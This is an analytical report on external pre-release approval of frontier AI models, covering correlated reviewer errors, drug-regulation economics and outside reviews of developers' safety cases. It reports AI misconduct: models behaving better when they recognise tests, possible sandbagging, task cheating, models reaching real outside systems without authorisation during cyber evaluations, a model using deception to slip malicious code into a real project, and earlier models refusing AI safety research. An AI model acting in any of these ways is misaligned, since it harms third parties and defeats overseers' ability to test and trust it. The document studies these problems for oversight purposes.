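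So an approver can be legally and financially independent of a developer and still miss most of what the developer missed. To catch more, it has to be good at different things. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that this makes joint failures less likely. If one method is strong exactly where the other is weak, the two could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system, and conclude that the level of dependence has to be measured.

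Suppose the approver in the example spends less effort on ordinary flaws, so that it misses 27.5% of them, and develops new methods that reduce its misses among hidden flaws to 40%. It still misses 30% of dangerous models overall, but it now stops 12.5 of the 20 that passed internal review, instead of 5. The new methods have to be reasonably good, because a reviewer can be very different from the developer but so inaccurate that a second ordinary review would have been better.

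An approver can share the developer's blind spots, most obviously by using the same tests. An approver that reruns the developer's test suite will find errors in how the developer ran the tests but no danger that the suite doesn't cover. Writing new scenarios helps. The UK AI Security Institute did this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it ran them in a version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic had released. If such a tool simulates the outside world unconvincingly, everyone who uses it may have the same problem.

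Information from the developer can mislead both internal and external reviewers. On the four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues use for audits, an auditor at the lower levels relies heavily on what the company provides. Only an auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A company may also honestly misunderstand its own safeguards, and an approver who works from its description will then misunderstand them too.

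Reviewers can also share training and assumptions. In software, a mistake in a shared specification can end up in every version, even when the teams work separately. The equivalent for AI is a badly set danger threshold that both reviewers use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria, which would reduce this risk.

Keeping reviewers apart can also limit communication that helps prevent errors. Boeing decided against using separately written software on its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important defence against errors in the requirements. An external approver faces a similar trade-off. Working closely with the developer, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, probably lowers the approver's miss rate because it sees more, but may make its misses more correlated with the company's if it comes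 to see the risks as the company does.

### Models that recognise tests

Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better in Anthropic's sandbox scenarios when it recognised them as tests. A model that does this can look safe to both the company and the approver, even if they wrote their tests separately.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The highest score went to Claude Opus 4.6, which several generations of Claude have since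 overtaken.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. Noticing a test is also different from acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness being measured.

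The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic and two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, all found that the model was much better than its predecessors at spotting tests, and it seemed to behave unusually well when it did. The outside reviews therefore faced the same obstacle as the internal one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with artificial scenarios, the model mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test recognition explained only part of its good results.

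Results from robot control are less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. But *SayDo* found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, yet still carried out a hazardous pour.

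Evaluation awareness has begun to limit what outside evaluators can conclude about the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which had three days to test the model. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment. The next version was even harder to test, since OpenAI found that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

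An evaluator may also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that would not issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned being tested too frequently for the results to be reliable. A voluntary tester can stop without a verdict, but under an approval rule the burden of proof or the deadline would then determine whether the model is released.

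These percentages include only awareness that a model puts into words. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always verbalise it. A fall in the reported rate could therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it says so less often.

Models can also make mistakes in recognizing tests. According to Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests, but in about 70% of samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

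When models recognise that they are being tested, an approver can block safe ones as well as miss dangerous ones. A model may behave badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute raised this possibility after Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises. If Astra did so only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies acted out of bounds after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated. An approver that dismissed such behaviour as an artefact of testing could miss a real danger.

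One response is to make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce the next step in each. Another model compared each real record with the simulated one and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every case in which either model had expressed suspicion of a test. Expressed suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but the models may have suspected a test without showing it, which could still explain the result.

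An outside approver would need access to the company's usage records to run this kind of test, and to the model's internal workings to repeat Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5. With neither, it would have to rely on the artificial tests that models recognise most easily.

### What anyone has measured

The studies above measure how often models recognise tests, and a few also measure how the models' behaviour changes when they do. None of them measures how often a complete release review misses a dangerous model, how often it blocks a safe one, or how often two reviews make the same mistake. The 20%, the 30% and the correlation of 0.5 are therefore assumptions, and so is any claim that a second review would catch most of what the first one missed.

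Release records can't easily show how many dangerous models a second review catches. A missed danger may come to light only if the model does harm, and if a model is never released, there is little chance to find out that it was safe. Agreement between reviewers doesn't settle the question either. When Anthropic assessed how far Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, METR's outside testing gave consistent results. Both may have been right, but they would also have agreed if they had missed the same problem. In the document containing that assessment, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which revealed something its earlier assessment had not fully taken into account.

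Directly measuring how many dangerous models a second review catches would require models whose flaws the experimenters already know. Software researchers have planted errors in programs to see which ones different methods find, and AI developers could similarly train known flaws into models and send them through both reviews without telling the reviewers. By the reasoning of Littlewood and colleagues, an approver would have to catch about 44 planted flaws in a row to show with 99% confidence that it misses no more than 10%. Only flaws that internal review has already missed would count, so if internal review misses one in five, the experimenters would need to plant about 220. They could plant only the kinds of flaw they had thought of, so the result might overstate how well both reviews catch other kinds.

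## How the prospect of a veto changes what developers do

An approval rule affects which models developers submit, how they test them beforehand and what they do while they wait. A veto can therefore make releases safer even if the approver never uses it, but it can also make a company's own checks worse. An experiment with planted flaws would miss these effects because it would measure only what an approver catches in the models submitted to it.

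### Why a higher bar leads to more testing

Most of the theory comes from research on medicines. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that knows whether its product is strong or weak, while the regulator knows only how common each kind is. The company can run up to two tests at its own expense, and the regulator sees the results. At each stage the company can apply for approval or withdraw. The regulator approves the product if it expects the quality to exceed a bar higher than the company's own.

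Suppose a product's quality is its chance of passing a test, and a regulator approves only products with an estimated quality of at least 41%. A company has a strong candidate estimated at 4/10 and a weak one at 3/10, with each estimate carrying the weight of ten earlier trials. One pass raises the strong candidate to 5/11 (45%), which is enough for approval. The weak one reaches only 4/11 (36%) after one pass and needs a second to qualify, at 5/12 (just under 42%). The company would profit from either product, so without the regulator it would sell either one untested, but with the regulator it must test first.

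The regulator still makes mistakes, because it sees the test results but not what the company knew at the start. If strong and weak candidates are equally common, products that pass one test have an average expected quality of about 41.6%. The regulator approves them all, although about 43% are weak candidates it would have refused had it known. If weak candidates are more common, the average falls below the approval threshold. The regulator then refuses at least some products that have passed only one test, and companies with weak candidates have to test again or withdraw.

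Withdrawals matter because an approver's refusals don't include them. Carpenter and Ting had reliable data on 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing, and companies had submitted only 16.7% of them to the FDA. The rest were abandoned or in limbo. This figure doesn't show how many companies gave up because of the veto, since many drugs don't work and companies would have dropped some of them anyway. The article's statistical tests don't measure the effect of having a veto either, because they compare approved drugs with one another.

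*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) looks more closely at when a company gives up. In its model the product is either good or bad, and neither the company nor the evaluator knows which. Both see the same research results and assign the same probability, q, to the product being good. The company pays for the research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator pays nothing for research, gains G from approving a good product and loses L from approving a bad one. If the evaluator had to decide at once, it would approve when qG exceeds (1−q)L, or equivalently when q exceeds L/(G+L). If L is nine times G, this cutoff is 90%.

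The company keeps testing until q reaches the evaluator's bar or falls so low that more research isn't worth paying for. How high the bar is depends on the evaluator's power:

- If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, the evaluator approves at the cutoff.
- If the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, it sets a higher bar, because the company pays for the extra research.
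- If the evaluator can commit to a bar in advance, it chooses one in between, because a bar that is too high makes companies give up early.

A higher bar for approval leads companies to test promising products more and abandon doubtful ones sooner. Suppose research and delay cost nothing, half of all products are bad, and the approver requires a 90% probability that a product is good. Every good product eventually passes, but so do 11% of the bad ones. Raising the bar to 99% cuts that to 1%. Once research costs money, companies also abandon some good products, and they abandon more of them as the bar rises. For AI, these would be false blocks that don't appear in any approver's records.

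Both sides do better when the evaluator commits to a standard in advance than when it can keep asking for more evidence. An AI approver that raised its standard halfway through a review would lose this advantage. Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research or delay is costly enough, the take-it-or-leave-it arrangement is best for the company and the evaluator combined. This supports a lighter veto but not self-approval, because the evaluator can refuse in all three arrangements.

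In both models, the approver can see the testing. Henry and Ottaviani note that a company could keep its results private and disclose them later without changing the outcome, but only if the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted. A developer that ran a hundred private evaluations and submitted the ten best could meet a high standard with weak evidence. An approval rule for AI would need to require a record of every relevant test, including the failures.

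A company that expects to seek approval again has a further reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies earn more from their newest products, so their profits depend on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can improve a company's chances of approval and shorten its wait. This incentive might be stronger in AI, where Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months.

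Drug regulation suggests that the incentive has limits. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Some of those studies may have needed more than five years. Still, companies did not finish most of this work in that time, even with the prospect of future applications, so an AI approver should be wary of accepting promises to test after release.

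### Relying on the other reviewer

Sah and Stiglitz's screeners relax their standards when they know that someone else also checks. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that posting more guards at nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks could make the facilities less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards might also shirk because they expect their colleagues to act, and an organisation that feels well protected might take more risks.

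Each of these problems could arise with AI approval. If the approver holds a copy of a model with its safeguards removed, thieves have one more place to steal it from. Internal reviewers might leave a hard question to the approver, while the approver assumes that a company with hundreds of pages of test results has already settled it. Executives might submit a model they have doubts about because they expect the approver to stop it if it is dangerous.

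How much shirking matters depends on how strongly each reviewer reacts to the other. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reexamines Sagan's illustration, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. But two guards who are each 60% effective and act independently are together 84% effective, which is still better than one guard alone. Mandatory external approval of AI deployments would usually mean going from one reviewer to two.

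Bunn also shows that the collapse depends on each new guard reducing everyone's effectiveness by a fixed amount. If each one instead reduces it by 5% of its current level, total effectiveness climbs to almost 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards. He adds that guards who think they can win are more likely to stand and fight. Safety staff at an AI company might likewise press an objection harder if an outside body could back it with a veto.

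According to Bunn, no public data showed how strong these effects were among guards. In the simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, adding guards could reduce security because of infiltration, and shirking made this worse. But the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, so it shows only what they would do if they were real and strong. Applying them to AI reviewers also relies on an analogy with guards. The analogy could be tested by planting flaws for internal reviewers to find. If they caught fewer once approval became mandatory, they would probably be relying on the approver.

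### Working to pass the test

A developer may also work harder on whatever the approver can see. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency when a court or another overseer can strike down its new rules. The overseer sees some of the agency's work, such as the written record, but not all of the analysis behind it. To avoid a veto, the agency puts too much effort into the visible work and too little into the rest. When the prospect of a veto changes what the agency does, the rules still get better, but the agency spends more effort than that improvement requires.

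By the same logic, an AI developer would put more effort into the approver's benchmarks and paperwork than into work the approver never inspects, such as monitoring. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that a more expert overseer would reduce the problem, but forcing the agency to disclose more would not, because the agency already wants to show its work. The second finding may not apply to AI, because a developer, unlike the agency in their model, may want to hide test results that would lead to a refusal.

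Developers can also train a model on the kinds of test the approver uses. This may remove a dangerous behaviour, or only stop it from appearing in tests. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but differently in deployment. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that recognising a test can account for part of a model's good behaviour, though they didn't show that Anthropic had trained the model to pass tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

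Repeated applications make the problem worse even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose an approver misses 30% of dangerous models, and a developer resubmits a dangerous model with superficial changes after each refusal. If the reviews were independent, the model would have an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. The true figure should be lower, because an approver that found a flaw once would look for it again. The approver could reduce it further by using new tests each time and requiring the developer to explain what it had fixed. It can announce in advance how much evidence it requires and still keep the tests secret.

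Approval might also protect a company from lawsuits. Henry and Ottaviani's basic model assumes that the company gains equally from the approval of good and bad products. Liability weakens that assumption, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers the approver missed. If approval came with immunity, the company would lose much of that reason. The argument for immunity is that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude from a theoretical model that regulation should replace liability for activities that greatly benefit others, but that liability should be used to discourage excessive experimentation where those benefits are small. Frontier models may bring outsiders both large benefits and large harms, so this doesn't settle whether AI approval should carry immunity,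 though the case for immunity is weak if the approver misses many dangers.

### Where the rule does not reach

Suppose a company's staff start using a model on day 0 and internal review clears it for public release on day 30. An approval rule covers only public release, and the approver takes 90 days to decide.

| Day | Public release | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Internal review still under way | Staff start using the model |
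| 30 | The company applies for approval | Use continues |
| 75 | The approver asks for more evidence | Use continues |
| 120 | The approver clears or refuses the model | Use continues either way |

Without the rule, the public would have had the model on day 30. Staff would have kept using it after that, so the risk from internal deployment exists with or without the wait. But the wait gives the company 90 more days as the only user, during which it can use the model to build a successor while outsiders have no chance to notice its flaws. If the approver refuses, the company can keep using a model that the approver considers too dangerous for the public.

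Slow approval also gives a company a reason to skip it for some models and use them only internally. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with medicine, where a failed drug sits on a shelf and does little harm. An unreleased AI model can still be used or stolen. For example, an approval rule for public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model.

Requiring approval before staff can use a model would close this gap, but the approver would have less evidence, because nobody would yet have used the model for real work. One compromise would allow internal use in stages, starting with a few staff and no access to critical systems, and require outside approval before each expansion.

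A rule based on new models can also miss a series of small updates. Suppose an update needs approval only if it adds more than 10% to the computing power used in training. Ten updates of 5% each would add 63% in total without triggering a review. The law could instead count all the computing power added since the last approved version, but it would still miss changes to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks. Scaffolding can make a model more dangerous without further training. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend new reviews after major changes along with continuous automated monitoring. Requiring full approval for every change, however, would delay safety fixes.

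Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to cover. Carpenter and Ezell note that an approver may know everything about the original model and never see a modified version. The people who modify the model may also lack the money and information to test it properly. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harms become clearer only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. Published weights are an extreme case, so the argument for review before release is especially strong. But the approver would have to judge both the submitted model and the most dangerous version that others could readily make from it.

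A developer might also release a model abroad first, which is allowed if the rule applies only to sales in one country but not if it applies to every release by a company based there. Other developers might never report to the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell think the companies supplying computing power could detect large unreported training runs, but this becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper.

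### Could these effects outweigh detection?

Changes in a developer's own review could matter more than what the approver catches. In the earlier example, internal review misses 20 of 100 dangerous models, and the approver stops about five of those 20 if the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5. If the prospect of a veto led the company to halve its misses to 10, that change alone would stop ten more dangerous models, about twice as many as the approver stops.

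Developers' reliance on the approver could cancel the benefit just as easily. At the same correlation, the whole gain from approval would disappear if internal review became lax enough to miss 31% of dangerous models instead of 20%. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, internal review would have to miss about 67% before approval made things worse. The benefit can therefore survive much more complacency when the approver uses different methods from the developer. If the approver merely reruns the developer's tests, there is almost no room for complacency, because the approver may also miss the additional dangerous models that a laxer internal review lets through.

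This calculation covers only models that developers submit. If a rule doesn't cover internal use or later modifications, some of the danger it keeps out of public releases could reappear there. How much would depend on what companies did with models they couldn't release. A veto would be most likely to improve developers' behaviour if the approver reviewed internal use in stages, saw failed test results as well as passing ones, and changed its tests between applications. The case for a veto is weakest if the approver uses tests developers already know, reviews only public releases, and grants immunity to whatever passes.

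## What outside reviewers have found in frontier AI companies' safety claims

Nobody has measured how often a release review misses a dangerous model, but outsiders have checked some of developers' arguments that their models are safe. Six such reviews came out between October 2025 and November 2026, one of Google DeepMind's work and five of Anthropic's. No reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, but several concluded that the developer had not properly shown it to be safe. On three occasions, outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to correct something it had believed or reported.

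### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances). Second, according to the company's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both steps hold, the company does not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

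Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the safety case with methods from safety engineering. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They worked from published documents, though Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

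Many of the gaps the reviewers found concerned what the company was claiming, and an approver who accepted the claim would not have known what it covered. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and filters around it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also included no conditions under which it would stop being valid, even though it relied on the model lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve.

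Google DeepMind justified the stealth requirement by claiming that ordinary supervision already stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage. The reviewers also found that it supported this claim with only a short paragraph of assertion, and they offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike crash, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, refutes the claim as they defined it. The crash was an accident, but if ordinary controls let through an error that large, they might also let through a deliberate one that looked the same.

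Barrett and colleagues found that the test results moderately supported the conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on those tests, but only weakly supported the conclusion that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Nothing ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They also objected that the company relied on product tests without any evidence about how it builds and supervises its models, an approach never accepted in aviation, nuclear power or medical devices.

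These flaws in the argument don't show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers also held the document to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. Some of the omissions are more forgivable in a research paper. The review came about ten months after the date on the model's documentation, too late to affect the launch.

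The reviewers' lack of authority also slowed their work. They spent much of their time reconstructing missing material, such as a hazard analysis and a system description. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked Google DeepMind for what was missing. An approver with the power to refuse incomplete applications could always do this.

### What Anthropic corrected after METR's questions

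METR had much more help from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's first report on sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already on the market. Two reviews came out with it, one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and one by METR.

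METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes more than nine weeks of work. METR staff read the unredacted report, samples of internal test data and a draft of the internal review. They also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each item on a checklist of assumptions that their judgment would depend on.

Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company monitors that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still misbehave. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

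METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It also couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. The review therefore depended on Anthropic's honesty, and the chain-of-thought correction happened because the company investigated its own answer in good faith.

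METR grades its objections by how they affect the report's main conclusion: a minor issue is very unlikely to change it, a significant one adds real uncertainty without changing it, and a critical one probably would change it. An earlier version of the 2025 review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review had 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 might have learned to act on misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing any reasoning about them. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model and agreed that the risk was low.

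METR's objections can't all count as things internal review had missed, because METR had the internal reviewers' draft while writing its own. The internal reviewers didn't lack access, either. For a later report, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to its internal stress-testing team and to technical staff more broadly, but only to some outsiders. METR's clearest contribution in 2025 was a set of pointed questions that Anthropic had to answer.

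### Right conclusions on weak evidence

In spring 2026 METR twice agreed with a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought Anthropic had not properly supported. Anthropic had launched the model before publishing its sabotage report. METR received the report on February 11, sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later and finished the review on March 4.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two major objections. One is that Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them or how this changed its behaviour. The other is that the company had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and drew mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

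While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. METR took the cheating, together with examples from elsewhere, as a sign that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour and possibly something more serious.

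After Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR had already dropped other objections because Anthropic's private explanations gave it information it had lacked. Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of experiments on the model's ability to secretly complete side tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

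Both major objections remained after the revision. In the updated version, METR was still unsure whether Opus 4.6 was as unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals as Anthropic claimed. But it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

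The staff survey came up again in May, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this time as Anthropic's main support for its claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same reassuring result as sixteen who put it at 1%.

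The count was also wrong. Five employees had first given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic went back to them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR's March reviews had repeated the mistake by stating that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. METR had taken the figure from Anthropic's account, and the error went uncorrected until METR examined the survey more closely.

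METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR argued that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, and that the acceleration alone might bring the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

METR (2026) states in the summary of its original May review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after Opus 4.6 was released, nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. An approver could have run similar tests before the launch but could not have known how public use would turn out.

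A lack of known incidents can also be misleading. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. These transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when they assessed that model in the spring.

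The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Because the incident happened in testing, it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use, and it might not have changed METR's verdict. But it was relevant evidence about that model, and it went unnoticed for about seven months. After finding it, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

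### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report covered its models as of July 15, 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company called Model 2 and used internally. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. METR had pressed both points in March. The company may have taken them from METR or reached them by itself, but its own reviewers had identified the same weaknesses by August. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which adds little independent evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

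METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

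If a model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, the next model needs a new safety argument, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few weeks later. An approver relying on METR's reasoning could have cleared the July models but would have had little basis for assuming their successors were safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples in it that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

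METR's other review of the same report drew on far more evidence. From mid-August to late October, its researchers analysed Anthropic's internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's work and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. It warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade.

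METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement can matter in practice even when both sides think the present risk is low, because Anthropic's policy ties stronger protections to its thresholds.

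The finding may also show the value of deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the internal data seems to have changed the reviewers' minds as well as their confidence. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so the public has to take part of the assessment on trust. A government approver could act on such findings without publishing them, though outsiders would then find it hard to judge whether it had acted well.

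### What government testers have found

The reviews above mostly examined arguments. Government institutes test the models directly, but the public can seldom find out whether developers fixed the flaws the institutes found. Because the administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, outsiders can't count how many flaws it found before release, how many of those the developers had missed, or how many they fixed.

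Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic then reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. METR at first objected that the company had not explained the change, but withdrew the objection after receiving a private explanation. Anthropic may have been responding to the institute's finding, but the public record doesn't show that the finding prompted the fix.

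A more serious finding came in July 2026, about a month after selected partners first received Mythos 5, when the UK institute asked the model to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model used deception to try to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack failed. The institute found that the model often acknowledged that its actions could harm real people and went ahead anyway.

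Anthropic then reran the episode from a chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the reruns, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only once events had reached that point, and the rate across ordinary tasks could be far lower. The institute had tested the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release products, so the result is a poor guide to how Fable 5 behaves for the public and a better one to Mythos 5, which partners use with fewer filters.

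This case comes closest, of all those here, to an outsider finding dangerous behaviour in a model that had already passed internal review. An approver would have found the behaviour in time only if it had run a similar test before June. The institute and Anthropic published their joint review on October 23, three months after the incident.

Outside testing also creates risks. All four incidents that Anthropic disclosed took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and the attack on the software project began in a government test. A law that required more testing of powerful models with their safeguards removed would also need to require secure test environments, or the approval process could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

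### What a power to refuse would have changed

| Review | Status of the models | Reviewers' view of the risk | Reviewers' view of the developer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1, in public use | Agreed it was low | Mostly adequate |
| METR, March 2026 | Opus 4.6, public for weeks | Agreed it was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak |
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in public use | No verdict | Important gaps |
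| METR, May 2026 | Opus 4.6, public for months | Agreed it was very low | Inadequate |
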